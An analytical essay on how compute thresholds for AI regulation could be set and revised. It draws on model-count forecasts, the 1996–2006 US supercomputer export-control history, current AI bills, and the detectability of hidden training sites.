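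The early evidence fits the forecast fairly well. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, already more than the low end of the forecast range for the end of the year. Only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the figure for Claude was speculative. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models above 10^25 a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would be about 45 at the end of 2025 and 69 at the end of 2026, a little below the median forecast of 77. A firm count would be better than this extrapolation, and the European Commission could supply one, since the AI Act requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

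Kumar and Manning's ranges included every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this check of their own is less informative because they built the forecast from data for 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree, but they use the same database.

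Epoch AI's forecast counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, so it understates the licensing work under a law that requires a license for each major update.

### Supercomputer exports, 1996–2006

The United States has already tried to keep a computing threshold up to date. During the 1990s it required licenses to export fast computers, which foreign governments could use to design weapons. It measured the computers' speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

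In January 1996, the government raised the main threshold from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). Tier 1 countries faced the fewest controls, and Tier 3 included China and Russia.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Most exports up to 2,000 MTOPS no longer need a license |
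| October 2000 | Limits of 45,000 MTOPS for Tier 2 and 28,000 for Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | Tier 2 merges into Tier 1; Tier 3 limit rises to 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Limit for countries such as China, India and Russia rises to 190,000 |
| April 2006 | Weighted TeraFLOPS replace MTOPS |

The threshold rose 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year on average, though changes to the tiers make the comparison rough. Officials usually cited the market as the reason for the increases. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributed the October increase to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Three months later, the bureau raised the threshold again in its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), which it described as the president's sixth revision.

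Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected repeatedly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that after the 1996 increase, computers went to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that exporters had sent illegally. According to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, the government approved exports of 4,092 fast computers to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, but only 141 needed a license, which involved a closer examination.

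GAO also questioned how officials chose each new threshold. The government had justified the 1999 levels by saying that such computers were "widely available" or that their export was "uncontrollable". GAO said it couldn't assess this because no law or regulation defined either term. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the case for that year's increase didn't address all the significant military uses of computers at the new speeds. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again found the justification inadequate, this time in a government report that concentrated on how easily buyers could get the machines.

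By then the measure had also stopped working. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because buyers could link many slower computers that needed no license. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO found that people had built clusters with a combined speed of up to 70,000. It later called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure. Officials did not replace it until 2006, after the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, had settled on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the formula into effect.

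GAO's reports show that officials can keep a threshold current for a decade without working out what people could do with the machines just below it, though they don't show that the higher limits led to any particular weapon. Raising a threshold to follow the market is defensible in export control, because refusing to sell something achieves little if the buyer can get it elsewhere. It makes much less sense for a safety license. If dozens of companies can build a model with a dangerous skill, the danger has spread, and a higher threshold would exempt all of them.

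### Who can move the line?

The AI rules and proposals differ in who can revise the threshold and in which direction.

| Instrument | Who can change the line | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | The Secretary of Commerce | Either |
| US chip export controls | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Either |
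| California SB 1047, vetoed | State officials, from 2027, for compute only | Either |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Either |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal officials | Up |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The secretary of the new department | Either, for "advanced" AI |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The treaty's own institutions | Down, as methods improve |

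The European Commission can change the EU's threshold or add others through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. That increase would cut the number of models above the threshold from 77 to 24, according to Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026. To cover any dangerous model among the other 53, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models below the threshold.

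Any change must also wait while Parliament and the Council decide whether to object, which usually takes three months and can take up to six. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, it drops by 44% in three months and by 68% in six. A new threshold could therefore be well out of date when it takes effect, unless the Commission has allowed for the delay.

California's process is slower. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting in January 2027, but legislators have to pass a new law to adopt them. This is reasonable while developers who cross the threshold have to publish documents, but it would be too slow for a threshold meant to prevent a catastrophe.

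The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its thresholds would help officials if too many ordinary models crossed 10^26 FLOP. But if officials can't also lower them, Congress would have to act whenever a smaller model turned out to be dangerous. There is already more pressure to raise a threshold than to lower it, because companies just above the line have a reason to lobby for an increase, while the people a lower line would protect may not know they are at risk. Supercomputer exporters had the same incentive, and the limits in the table above only rose.

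### Fixed, scheduled, relative and capability-triggered lines

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the largest training run uses 10^27. A government could set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and leave it there, lower it threefold a year on a published schedule, or keep it at a tenth of the largest run. The last row of the table shows the compute the ability would require if Ho's best guess is right.

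| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Scheduled line, falling threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Relative line, if the largest run grows fivefold a year | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Compute needed for the dangerous ability, falling tenfold a year | 10^25 | 10^23 |

At that rate, none of the three lines would stop the ability from spreading. By the third year, the scheduled line would be 37 times too high and the fixed line 1,000 times too high. The relative line would be more than 3,000 times too high even if the requirement fell only threefold a year.

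Reproducing the ability would also become cheap. The computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $112 million at the prices used earlier, and AI chips have recently delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year. If chips kept improving at that rate for three years, reproducing the ability would cost about $1.3 million if the compute required fell threefold each year, or about $34,000 if it fell tenfold each year.

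A fixed threshold makes planning easy. Its main fault as a safety measure is that the models just below it become more capable every year, while more models cross it and officials spend time on ones that are no longer unusual.

A schedule at least moves the threshold in the right direction and tells developers in advance where it will be, but the rate is hard to choose. If the requirement only halved each year, the scheduled threshold above would be about three times too low after three years and would cover many models that lack the dangerous ability. Officials could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by using the schedule for notification rather than licensing, since filing a form unnecessarily burdens developers much less than waiting for a license they shouldn't need.

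Relative thresholds keep a regulator's workload steady, but they let one company's decision change everyone else's duties. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised it ninefold. That would have moved a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o from well above the threshold to below it, without making the model any safer.

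The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret. Kumar and Manning's version would at least fix the threshold at the start of each three-month period, so a rival's surprise release couldn't change it partway through.

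A capability-triggered threshold moves when tests show that it is in the wrong place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) rejects tests as the direct trigger for a pause because they could miss unknown risks, but would use them to calibrate the compute threshold over time. It also proposes letting regulators revise the threshold quickly.

Suppose evaluators find a dangerous skill in a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and officials lower the threshold to half that. If the compute needed for the skill falls threefold a year, developers could reach it below the new threshold after about seven and a half months. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so in less than four. Lowering the threshold in response to evaluations uses real evidence of danger and avoids guessing a rate years ahead, but the first dangerous model always comes before the correction.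 If its developer has published the weights, lowering the threshold affects only later models.

Tests are better for adjusting a threshold than for replacing one. Regulators should raise a licensing threshold only with evidence that the newly exempted models lack dangerous skills, even after cheap fine-tuning. They should be able to lower it as soon as one model below it has shown such a skill. Making the threshold harder to raise than to lower would counter industry pressure to raise it.

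### How low can a line go?

A government can keep lowering a threshold, but at some point it can no longer find the people who cross it. This is a serious problem for a ban or a treaty, which has to stop training that developers intend to keep secret. It matters less for an ordinary license, because a company that wants to sell its model has to show it to customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Outsiders also can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites near the upper end are hard to hide.

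The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, so the figure is stronger evidence that sites of that size can be detected than that smaller ones can't.

If 10,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, as estimated earlier, a site slightly too small to detect reliably could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within a year. Enforcing a ban below that level would depend on other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain more effective as the threshold falls. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million produced to the companies that own them, although tracing doesn't always identify the building that houses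 them.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a site of 10,000 H100s could reproduce it in a year-long run after about 20 months, or after about 10 months if the fall is tenfold. If states agreed on a treaty and then spent two years negotiating its inspections, they could find that the threshold they needed to enforce was already below the amount of compute they could detect.

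Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would need research restrictions like those in MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett works at MIRI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on MIRI's view of the danger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find efficient methods before starting a large training run. A limit on individual training runs would leave many of those experiments legal, so the compute needed to reach a given capability could keep falling even if every developer obeyed the limit.

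Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a widely known method. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model, and compute thresholds would probably no longer work. Restricting research could delay this, but a government would find it harder to verify research restrictions in another country than to count the chips there.
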